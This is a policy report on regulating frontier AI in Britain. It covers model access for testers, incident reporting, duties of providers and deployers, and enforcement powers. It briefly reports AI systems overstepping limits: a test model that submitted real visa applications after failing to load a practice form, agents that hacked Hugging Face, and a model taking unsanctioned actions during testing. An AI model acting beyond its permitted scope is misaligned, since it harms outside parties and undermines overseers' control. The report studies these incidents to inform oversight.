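A British statute requiring access before a British launch would have helped with some of these models. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to weigh a legal duty against the White House's informal request when they launched Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. They would probably have given AISI access or delayed their British launches, and the White House would have known that its request might cost American companies sales. But the statute would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was not offered in Britain. And if Washington had issued an order, as it did in June, American companies would have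 obeyed it rather than the British statute.

Ministers now cite the risk of losing access as a reason not to legislate. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Companies do sometimes withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a version of its Llama model out of the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation there. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models in the EU, where the AI Act requires far more of them than a few weeks of testing. Britain is a smaller market, so it can demand less of companies. Still, it lost access in September without having passed any law, and a short duty that companies already mostly meet would give them little reason to leave.

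### What existing laws allow

The EU's AI Act has the closest thing to a general right of access. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documents that a provider of a general-purpose model must already keep, and any further information it needs to check that the provider is complying. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, where the two can settle what the request should cover.

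Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly when the documents were not enough to check compliance, or when it wants to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an API, the connection that software uses to query a model, or by other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

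Both articles have applied since August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have announced any use of either, although it could request information without telling the public. The articles are better suited to investigating a model after launch than to testing it before, as they don't give the AI Office a fixed period to test each new model. The act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company has put on the EU market, so they largely don't cover models used only internally.

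Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act are broader in some ways. It can serve an information notice demanding anything it needs for its online safety work, make a company generate information the company doesn't yet hold, and watch an algorithm run in real time. It can also order a report by a "skilled person", an outside expert whom Ofcom appoints or approves and the company pays. The company must help the expert. An AI body with this power could, for example, get a specialist audit of a company's computer security without employing the specialists itself.

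Ofcom has often used information notices, but they are harder to enforce against companies without offices in Britain. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan for ignoring a notice. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay.

The American state laws focus on reports and audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the deadlines for reporting incidents in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

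| Law | What it provides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents, answers, access to the model | In force since August 2026, no announced use |
| UK Online Safety Act | Information, live demonstrations, skilled-person reports | In force and in use, for online services the act covers |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
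| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Of these, only Article 92 gives a public authority routine access to a frontier model, and even then the authority must first have a reason to investigate.

### Incident reports

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that without a legal duty, companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. Some report promptly. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. The model had failed to load a practice copy of the form, so it found the real one on the department's website and used that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building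 Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself told the government and that the department processed none of the forms.

The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the reporting process. However, the detailed practices that three federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

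A legal duty to report incidents can also miss serious ones if its threshold is too high. California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state's law covers loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer, so a break-in at another company that injures nobody can fall outside it. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

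Britain places no equivalent duty on frontier developers. The government plans to make companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, according to the Telegraph story that Butcher summarises. That would help, but a water company may not know which model was involved in an attack on it or why the attack happened, and the model's developer is much more likely to know.

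Neither 15 days nor 72 hours is clearly the right deadline. An AI agent can do a great deal of damage in three days, but a company rarely understands an incident that quickly. A British law could require a short notice within 24 hours of discovery and a full account within 15 days. It should cover near misses such as the visa forms, because a model reaching a real system by mistake matters even if nobody is harmed. The drawback is that companies may report everything to be safe, and AISI would need staff to sort the important reports from the trivial ones.

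Reports from developers would also leave out many open-weight models, because developers do not see how people use them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). AISI would therefore also need to take reports from victims and independent researchers.

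### What Boeing's inspectors missed

A body that can demand documents still has to decide how far to trust the people who wrote them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider could, but they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion.

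The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not know this. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after false sensor readings set off the software, killing 346 people.

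An investigation published in 2020 by the transport committee of the House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated, and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve these employees individually and allowed it to penalise managers who interfere with them.

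An AI company can retrain a model or loosen its filters after AISI has finished testing, much as Boeing changed MCAS after the early safety assessment, so the law should require companies to report such changes. AISI should also be able to see raw test results and question the people who ran the tests without a manager in the room. It can't repeat every test, but it could rerun a few chosen at random.

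The case also shows the limits of legal powers. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft and demanded any document it wanted, but it lacked the time and staff to know what to ask for.

Illinois's audits will use outside auditors from 2028, which should be better than companies checking themselves. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Britain could copy Ofcom's skilled-person rule, so that AISI chooses the auditor and the company pays.

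### Staff who raise concerns

Employees can tell testers about things that aren't in any report, such as a safety test that managers cut short. At present, outsiders often hear from employees only after they resign. The former OpenAI and Anthropic staff who spoke to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in October had already left over safety concerns. Former employees can no longer look anything up, and their knowledge quickly goes out of date.

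British law already protects workers who reveal a danger to health or safety or a breach of a legal duty, and an employer can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop them. The protection is strongest when they go to an organisation on an official list of "prescribed persons". Ministers could add AISI to that list by order, without a new act. This would be one of the easiest improvements to make, and it would cover a fair number of frontier researchers, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

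Most of the other researchers work in California. California law protects staff who assess serious AI risks if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not mention foreign governments, so an engineer in San Francisco who reported a risk to AISI might be fired and have no protection under that law. Britain can't fix this alone. It could ask California to pass on relevant reports, but California would have to agree and the companies would probably object.

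The body also has to protect people whose reports turn out to be wrong. An engineer may see one alarming result and not know that colleagues have already explained it. Before drawing conclusions, AISI should check each report by running a test or requesting documents, without revealing who came forward.

### Trade secrets and model weights

AISI sees unreleased products from competing companies, and a leak could seriously harm one of them. The usual legal safeguard is to make leaking a crime. Ofcom's staff can be prosecuted for disclosing a company's information without authority, and an act for AISI could include the same offence. A company should be able to limit what AISI may publish by marking information as a trade secret, but not to withhold that information from AISI.

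Model weights need more caution, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Geoffrey Irving, who has since left his post as AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. A second copy in a government building would give thieves another target. AISI can keep doing most of its work on the companies' computers. For the few tests that examine a model's internal workings, the company can run AISI's code on its own machines and return the results. The company could tamper with a test, but for now that risk seems smaller than the risk of theft.

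Companies can fairly ask whether AISI is careful enough. In the incident AISI disclosed in August, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Any law that requires companies to report incidents and secure their models should require the same of the testers.

### Drafting a model access clause

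The clause should apply to any company that offers a frontier model in Britain, and cover all of that company's frontier models. It would then have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic sells other models in Britain, though the duty would be difficult to enforce for a model offered only in America. Access would start four weeks before anyone outside the company, including selected partners, gets the model, or when the company starts relying on it for substantial internal work, whichever is earlier. A significant change to the model or its safeguards would start a shorter period of testing. "Substantial internal work" is hard to define, and regulations would probably have to revise the definition every year or so.

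AISI should get at least the same access to a model as the company's own safety testers. That means the version planned for release, a version with the filters off, the model's written reasoning, all of the company's test results, including the bad ones, and a technical employee to answer questions. It would not include a copy of the weights. AISI should have to give written reasons for any request for more access.

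Four weeks is long enough for AISI's automated tests and a follow-up by specialists, but too short for its most thorough trials. It also fits within the 30 days in Trump's executive order if the two governments test at the same time. If AISI had to wait for the Americans to finish, the two reviews would take about two months. OpenAI launched Sol and Luna 19 days after Astra, so AISI should be free to shorten or skip testing for minor variants. Documents could have a separate deadline of ten working days from a written request.

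AISI and the companies should each protect the other's information. AISI would use what it learns only for safety work, would pass it to a regulator only under rules set out in the act, and would tell a company within a day if it lost control of the company's information. The companies' 2023 promise to keep no logs of AISI's tests would become a legal duty, and they could not train their models on the tests. If a foreign government asked a company to withhold a model, the company would have to tell AISI within one working day unless that country's law forbade the disclosure. The company could withhold the model under a binding foreign order, but not in response to an informal request.

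A company that refuses a request should face a fine large enough to matter to a business worth hundreds of billions of pounds. The fine for false answers should be higher, because they can leave AISI wrongly reassured. If a company releases a frontier model without giving AISI the access the law requires, the act should also require AISI to announce this within two working days of the launch. AISI could start making such announcements now, under its voluntary agreements, if ministers let it.

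## Setting duties for providers and deployers

Access to models and documents helps an AI body find out what went wrong, but to hold anyone to account, the body must also be able to point to a duty that somebody failed to perform. Without such a duty, it may be able to explain how an AI system harmed people but have no grounds for requiring anyone to act.

Duties are hard to divide between providers and deployers because several organisations usually contribute to one system. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a bank, hospital or council uses the product. Each can plausibly blame the others. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in its September report that whoever is best able to prevent the harm should be responsible for it. This is a good principle, but applying it requires detailed knowledge of who did what.

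### A council that wrongly rejects benefit claims

Suppose an English council buys software to sort housing benefit claims. A small company makes the software, which uses a large AI company's general-purpose model to read claimants' letters and bank statements. The software labels each claim "likely eligible", "check" or "likely ineligible". Council staff make the final decision, but they have about four minutes for each "likely ineligible" claim and nearly always agree with the label.

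Some claimants belong to savings clubs, in which friends or relatives pay into a pot every month and take turns to receive all of it. These clubs are common in some Caribbean, African and South Asian communities in Britain. A member who receives the pot is mostly getting their own savings back, but the model counts the money as income, so the council rejects people who qualify.

The product maker had tested the software on 2,000 old claims and found that it labelled 96 per cent of them correctly. Of the 80 claims it got wrong, 30 were among the 100 that came from savings club members. The error rate was 30 per cent for members and less than 3 per cent for everyone else (50 out of 1,900). The company did not notice this difference because it calculated only the overall figure.

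| | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model sometimes misreads unusual payments | Training, updates and terms of use | Warn customers about the weakness |
| Product maker | The product would judge benefit claims and was 96 per cent accurate overall | The labels, the instructions to the model and the testing | Compare error rates between groups, and label unusual payments "check" |
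| Council | Its claimants, its staff's workload and the results of appeals | Whether to use the product, and how long staff spent on each claim | Try the product alongside ordinary decisions, and look for patterns in appeals |

The product maker could have prevented the errors most easily, since it already had the test results. But only the council could give its staff more time or see that an unusual number of rejected claimants were winning their appeals.

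### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act does not bind an English council, but the human rights committee thought it might be "a useful point of departure" for British duties, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026). For products like this one, the Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

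Whether the software is high-risk therefore depends on what it does when it "sorts" claims. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's guide to this part of the act, covers systems that decide who gets a benefit. The Commission explains that software that only recommends which official should assess a claim falls outside the category, because it does not evaluate the claimant. The council's product does evaluate claimants, so it would almost certainly be high-risk, even though a member of staff makes the final decision.

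As the provider of the high-risk system, the product maker would have most of the duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces them as amended in July 2026. The company would need a quality management system, technical documents and an entry in an EU database, and would have to correct the product if it did not comply. The act also sets requirements for accuracy, data and human oversight. The data rules include a check for bias, so a score of 96 per cent across all claimants would probably not be enough. For benefits software, the company does the required assessment itself before sale, so outsiders may not notice a poor assessment until claimants start losing money.

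The model provider's duties would be lighter. It would have to agree in writing with the product maker what information, technical access and other help it would supply. Another part of the act, in force since August 2025, requires it to document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. It would not have to check how the model handles housing benefit claims, which is reasonable for a company with thousands of business customers.

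As the deployer, the council would have to follow the product's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Four minutes a claim looks like too little support. The council would also have to tell claimants about the system and monitor its performance. If the council had reason to think the system threatened people's rights, it would have to stop using the system and inform the product maker and the authorities. A run of successful appeals could be such a reason.

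The council would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is rather short. In Britain a late housing benefit appeal can arrive more than a year after the decision, by which time the council might have deleted the record of how the software labelled the claim.

Before it first uses such a system, a public body must also assess the likely effect on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. The assessment covers who might suffer which specific harms, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. It would have helped claimants only if somebody had thought of savings clubs. Local advice charities might have thought of them, but the act does not require the council to consult charities.

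Roles under the act can change. If the council had instead used a general-purpose chatbot to judge claims, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a software company. The original provider would normally have to give the council documents, explain known faults and let it test the system. However, the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A line in the terms of use could therefore leave a council with a provider's duties but much less of the information it needs to perform them. Britain should not copy that exemption.

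None of the high-risk duties would protect claimants yet, even in the EU. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July to delay them. The new date for systems of this kind is 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. The duties were delayed partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. By October they had published one, on quality management.

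Older systems that public authorities already use have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030 according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. But the amendment did not weaken the council's duties. The pre-amendment text in the European Commission's *Article 26* matches the amended version.

### What current British law covers

British law puts most of the responsibility on the council. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it puts people of a particular race at a disadvantage and the council can't justify it. This is true even if the council didn't intend the disadvantage or know about it. As a public body, the council must also consider in advance how its policies affect equality.

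The Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in 2020, when it ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not release the police from their own duty. The council in the benefits case would need its own evidence that the product was fair, and should refuse to buy it without that evidence.

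The Equality Act is much less useful against the two companies, because they sell to the council and don't provide a service to claimants. They could be liable for knowingly helping the council to discriminate, but neither knew that the council was discriminating. A company that never compares its results by group is therefore legally safer than one that does and ignores what it finds.

Data protection law covers the letters and bank statements. The council decides why and how to use them, so it is mainly responsible for using them fairly. If it makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, claimants have a right to learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and have a person review it. The council would say that a member of staff decided every claim, but it is less clear whether four minutes of nearly automatic agreement counts as meaningful involvement. The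 Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) calls for clearer law on this and states that a "human in the loop" alone is not enough.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is gaining useful powers to enforce this law. William Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that it would be able to compel witnesses and require companies to pay for a technical report by an outside expert. The ICO must also write a code of practice on automated decisions. But Malcolm said it was often hard to see where in a supply chain a decision was made, or whether it was made in Britain.

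Claimants can appeal to a tribunal, which can correct an individual decision. But a claimant who wins may still never learn that software misread their bank statement, and the tribunal would not normally investigate other people's claims. Government policy requires central departments to publish records of important algorithmic tools, but only encourages councils to do so. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry* is right that equality and data protection law already apply to some uses of AI but were not designed for advanced systems.

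### The committee's proposed due diligence duties

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI to carry out due diligence, meaning reasonable steps to find and prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The duties would depend on an organisation's role and how serious the risk was. The committee has not drafted the clauses. Rijo reports that it would put broad principles in the act and leave the detail to codes of practice, because a regulator can update a code faster than parliament can amend a statute.

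For software that judges benefit claims, a code might say:

- The model provider tells its business customers about known weaknesses, and warns them before an update changes how the model behaves.
- The product maker tests the product on claims like those the council receives, compares error rates between groups, shows the council the results and repeats the tests after a significant update.
- The council runs the product alongside ordinary decisions for three months before relying on it, gives staff enough time to disagree with it, and reviews successful appeals every month.

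The change would affect companies most, because a regulator could act against the product maker for poor testing without first proving that the council had discriminated. The act should also stop companies from using contracts to pass on liability for their own failures, since councils and small software companies have little bargaining power against a large AI provider.

Due diligence is a duty to take care, but an organisation can take care and still harm people. If the old claims had not recorded who belonged to a savings club, the product maker might have compared results by age, sex and ethnic group and still missed the problem, and claimants would have lost just as much money. The council should therefore have to correct the decisions and pay what it owes, even if nobody was careless. It should then recover the cost from the companies if one of them was at fault. *Human Rights and the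 Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, a submission by academics to the committee, calls for a liability framework that deals with several actors at once.

### Many regulators, but little money for this case

Britain has at least 13 regulators whose remits include AI, but the three that gave evidence to the committee have no power to approve products in advance. Medical devices are a partial exception, because some diagnostic software needs certification before sale whether or not it uses AI.

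In the benefits case, the ICO could look at the use of personal data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) at discrimination. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman handles complaints about councils, but usually does not take a case if the person can appeal to a tribunal. Mary-Ann Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, told the committee that healthcare was well regulated, so her staff could work through its existing regulators. She gave social security as an example of a less regulated area.

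The EHRC has strong powers to gather evidence and can examine the data behind a system it suspects of discrimination, but it lacks money. It has taken on extra work, such as gender pay gap reporting, while its budget has been frozen at £17.1 million. In February it expected a small cost-of-living increase for the coming year. The government had promised to discuss future AI capacity with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC.

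Ofcom has about 60 AI specialists but would have no role in a benefits case. It also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the main forum where digital regulators share what they know about AI. The other members are the ICO and the regulators for competition and financial services. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom thought four members was about right, partly because coordination gets harder as a group grows. He may well be right, but the current membership leaves out the EHRC, the regulator most concerned with discrimination.

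### Should duties fall on the user or the developer?

Ministers have generally preferred to regulate AI at the point of use. The best argument for this is that the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The EHRC used AI to group more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes, which people then reviewed. Stephenson said the work would otherwise have taken several years or several hundred thousand pounds. Putting a response under the wrong theme would not leave anyone unable to pay their rent, but a mistake in a benefit claim could. A regulator that looks at uses can concentrate on the benefit claims, and it can start under existing laws.

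People who want duties on developers reply that a deployer often can't see the fault, let alone fix it. If 100 councils bought the same product, each would have to discover the savings club problem separately, while the developer could fix it once for all of them. The academics' submission argues that intervention is likely to work best while people are still deciding what to build and how to design it. Even the regulators partly agree. Malcolm said the ICO tried to influence developers early, and Breeze valued Ofcom's contact with AISI because Ofcom has no powers over companies further up the supply chain.

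Supporters of placing duties at the point of use can reasonably reply that a model provider cannot foresee every use, and that if it were responsible for all of them it might forbid sensitive ones. Councils would then lose some useful products, and overworked staff might paste claims into an ordinary chatbot instead. Deployers might also take less care if they expected the provider to pay.

But these objections apply mainly to a duty to prevent all harm. They are much weaker against a duty to test for foreseeable faults, disclose the results and warn customers about changes, because a developer controls all three. Large companies may also accept some of these duties. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies told the committee they would welcome more harmonised standards across countries, which suggests that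 conflicting national rules worry them at least as much as regulation itself.

Facial recognition shows why both providers and deployers need duties. Stephenson cited a November 2025 Home Office report which found that the algorithm used with the police national database had false positive rates of up to 9.9 per cent for black women. The algorithm's developer is best placed to reduce that figure. But Stephenson also said that police in London had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations, and a better algorithm would not change where police put the cameras.

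On balance, the law should make deployers answer for their decisions and developers answer for what they knew or should have tested. In the benefits case, the product maker's duty matters most because one extra calculation would have revealed the problem. Dividing these duties is harder with open-weight models, since the original developer may not know who has downloaded its model. In that case, the product maker should do more of the testing, because it chose the model and knows what the product is for.

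### Passing cases between a central body and a regulator

A rejected claimant does not know whether the fault lies in the model, the product or the council. Even if Britain created the single contact point that the human rights committee wants, sector regulators would still handle many of the cases. A rule for passing them on could work like this:

1. Whoever receives a complaint or incident report keeps responsibility for it until another body accepts it in writing.
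2. A sector regulator takes the case if the deployer may have broken a rule that the regulator enforces.
3. The central AI body takes it if the cause seems to lie in a model or product that several organisations use, or if no regulator has the power to act.
4. If both are true, the regulator deals with the deployer and the central body deals with the model or product. The central body gives the regulator its first technical findings within 20 working days.
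5. A regulator has five working days to accept a case, and may refuse only if it lacks the legal power. If two bodies disagree, the central body decides within another five.

In the benefits case, the EHRC would take the complaint about the council, with help from the ICO on the use of personal data. The central body would test the product with savings club payments, find out which other councils had bought it and warn them. The claimant would deal only with the EHRC.

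The main risk is that the central body would send the EHRC far more cases than it could afford to handle. No regulator can investigate everything, so a regulator that accepts a case should have to decide what to do with it and tell the claimant, but not necessarily investigate it. The central body should also lend specialists to regulators that have the legal powers but not the technical staff. Parliament would need to give the central body and the regulators clear permission to share information. Computer Weekly reported that Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, argued for such legal gateways between regulators, partly to stop large technology companies from playing one regulator off against another.

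## Enforcing the rules: orders, penalties and the power to stop a system

Passing a case to the right regulator helps only if that regulator can make a company act, and no regulator in Britain can do that for frontier models. Parliament could provide six tools, ranging from a public announcement to a ban on further training. Each needs its own rules on evidence, decisions and appeals.

### Six tools, from mildest to most severe

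The table gives one workable version. It assumes that AISI tests the models and a separate regulator gives the orders.

| Tool | Evidence needed | Who decides | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding | A test result that AISI has reproduced, or a recorded refusal to cooperate | AISI | Days, with 48 hours for the company to correct errors | Judicial review |
| Required plan | A weakness that could plausibly cause serious harm | The regulator's staff | Ten working days for the company to submit a plan | Internal review, then a tribunal |
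| Binding order | A breach of a duty, more likely than not | A senior official at the regulator | Two to six weeks | Tribunal, and the order normally waits |
| Fine | The same, plus evidence of how serious the breach was and what the company gained | A panel that did not run the investigation | Six months to two years | Tribunal, which can change the amount |
| Restriction or recall | Reasonable grounds to expect serious harm that milder tools would not prevent | The regulator's chief executive | Hours or days | A judge within a week, and the order applies meanwhile |
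| Halt to release or training | Reasonable grounds to expect catastrophic harm | The chief executive and a board member for 14 days, then a court | Hours | A judge within three working days, and the order applies meanwhile |

Requiring the developer to produce a plan would often be enough. After AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, a regulator could have required OpenAI to set out how it would make attacks on outsiders rarer, by when, and how AISI could check. The regulator would not have had to prove that the model was too dangerous to release.

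The regulator may have to halt a system on weaker evidence than it would need for a fine, even though a halt is its harshest tool. A fine punishes something that has already happened, so the regulator can spend a year proving it. A halt is meant to prevent harm, and there may be no conclusive proof until the harm occurs. Acting on such weak evidence is tolerable only if the first order is brief and a judge examines it quickly.

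British workplace law already distinguishes orders to fix a breach from orders to stop dangerous work. A Health and Safety Executive inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, and an appeal suspends it. If the inspector thinks the work carries a risk of serious injury, they can serve a prohibition notice that stops it at once, even if nobody has broken a rule. A prohibition notice stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal lifts it.

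### What three existing laws allow

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on an EU-wide scale. The act calls these demands requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, so they work much like orders. During talks with the Commission, a provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

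Article 101 caps the fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The process is likely to be slow. Under the EU's separate law on online platforms, the Commission took two years to fine X after opening proceedings in December 2023.

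Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying revenue is, roughly, revenue from the services the act covers. Ofcom first issues a provisional notice and considers the company's reply. Its final decision can also require the company to make specific changes. On appeal, the Upper Tribunal considers only whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally, not whether its decision was right.

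Ofcom has to go to court for the most severe measures. A judge can order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a website, or order internet providers and app stores to block it. The judge can make an interim order before Ofcom has proved its case, if a breach is likely and the risk to people in Britain is too serious to wait until then. Interim orders are a useful precedent for AI because they let a judge decide in an emergency without requiring full proof.

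New York's RAISE Act is much weaker. From January 2027, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximums of $10 million and $30 million and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the fines and removed the ban. The resulting law is about disclosure and includes no power to stop a system.

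### A maximum fine against a month of sales

Suppose a company had worldwide revenue of $40 billion last year, about $3.3 billion a month, and a new model would raise its sales by 15 per cent. Releasing the model a month early, without the testing the law requires, would bring in an extra $500 million. For simplicity, assume that each law covers the breach and that all the company's revenue counts.

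| Law | Maximum fine | Fine compared with the extra $500 million | Chance of paying the maximum at which the company breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of $40 billion = $1.2 billion | 2.4 times | 42% |
| Online Safety Act | 10% of $40 billion = $4 billion | 8 times | 12.5% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | None |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | None |

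The company would earn back New York's first fine in under an hour and a half. Even with a fine as large as Europe's, it would still expect to gain from launching early if it put its chance of paying the maximum below 42 per cent, and regulators seldom impose the maximum.

These figures are based on sales, not profit. If half the extra revenue were spent on computing power, the break-even chances would fall to 21 per cent and about 6 per cent. Growth has the opposite effect, because the EU bases its fine on the previous year's revenue. If the company's revenue has since doubled, the extra month is worth $1 billion in sales, while the maximum fine is still $1.2 billion.

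A one-month lead over competitors may also be worth more to a company than a month's sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that expected to win lasting customers by launching first might accept even the maximum British penalty as a cost of business.

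So the regulator needs the power to issue orders as well as fines. If it can order a company to withdraw an untested model until AISI has tested it, the company loses most of the month it hoped to gain by skipping the test. Parliament could also set the minimum fine at twice the revenue from the breach, although the regulator and the company would argue for a long time about how much revenue that was.

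### Acting first or proving it first

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, without going to court first. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. The authority acted over privacy, not catastrophic risk, but the case showed that a regulator can stop a popular AI service within days and that the company may fix the problem to return.

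A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would create a similar power on a larger scale. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of AI systems it judged capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the government could also restrict a model instead of shutting it down. But "capable of" is a loose test. Many frontier models might meet it with their filters off, and the department would then need other criteria to choose among them.

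Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in a draft federal bill that Politico published on 16 October. In June, the company had proposed letting governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that it also wanted penalties tied to global revenue, rising with each repeat offence. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the penalty amounts in the October draft are in brackets or blank.

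The draft would work like this:

1. Outside evaluators check each covered model every 180 days and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they find an imminent risk.
2. If the department wants to block the model, it asks a federal court in Washington and makes its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings.
3. It must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
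4. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and considers the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. If the department wins, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency could suspend a model under the draft. Critics mainly object that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode points out that the draft tells the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. It would also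 never let the department set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, or for what counts as a safe model.

The incidents of 2026 show how hard the test is to meet. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody, and there is no public sign that it threatened damage near $1 billion. AISI's results on Astra came only from simulations. A court would probably have found neither risk imminent. Tests before release can reveal a model's abilities and tendencies, but they rarely show when somebody will be hurt.

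A regulator should also need less proof when the potential harm is larger. In the example above, a 14-day hold would cost the company about $233 million in sales. To justify that cost, the hold would have to lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 23 percentage points, but the chance of a $100 billion disaster by only about a quarter of a percentage point. This calculation ignores users' losses and assumes that two weeks is long enough to fix the problem. Even so, a single fixed standard of proof would be too strict for the largest harms or too loose for smaller ones.

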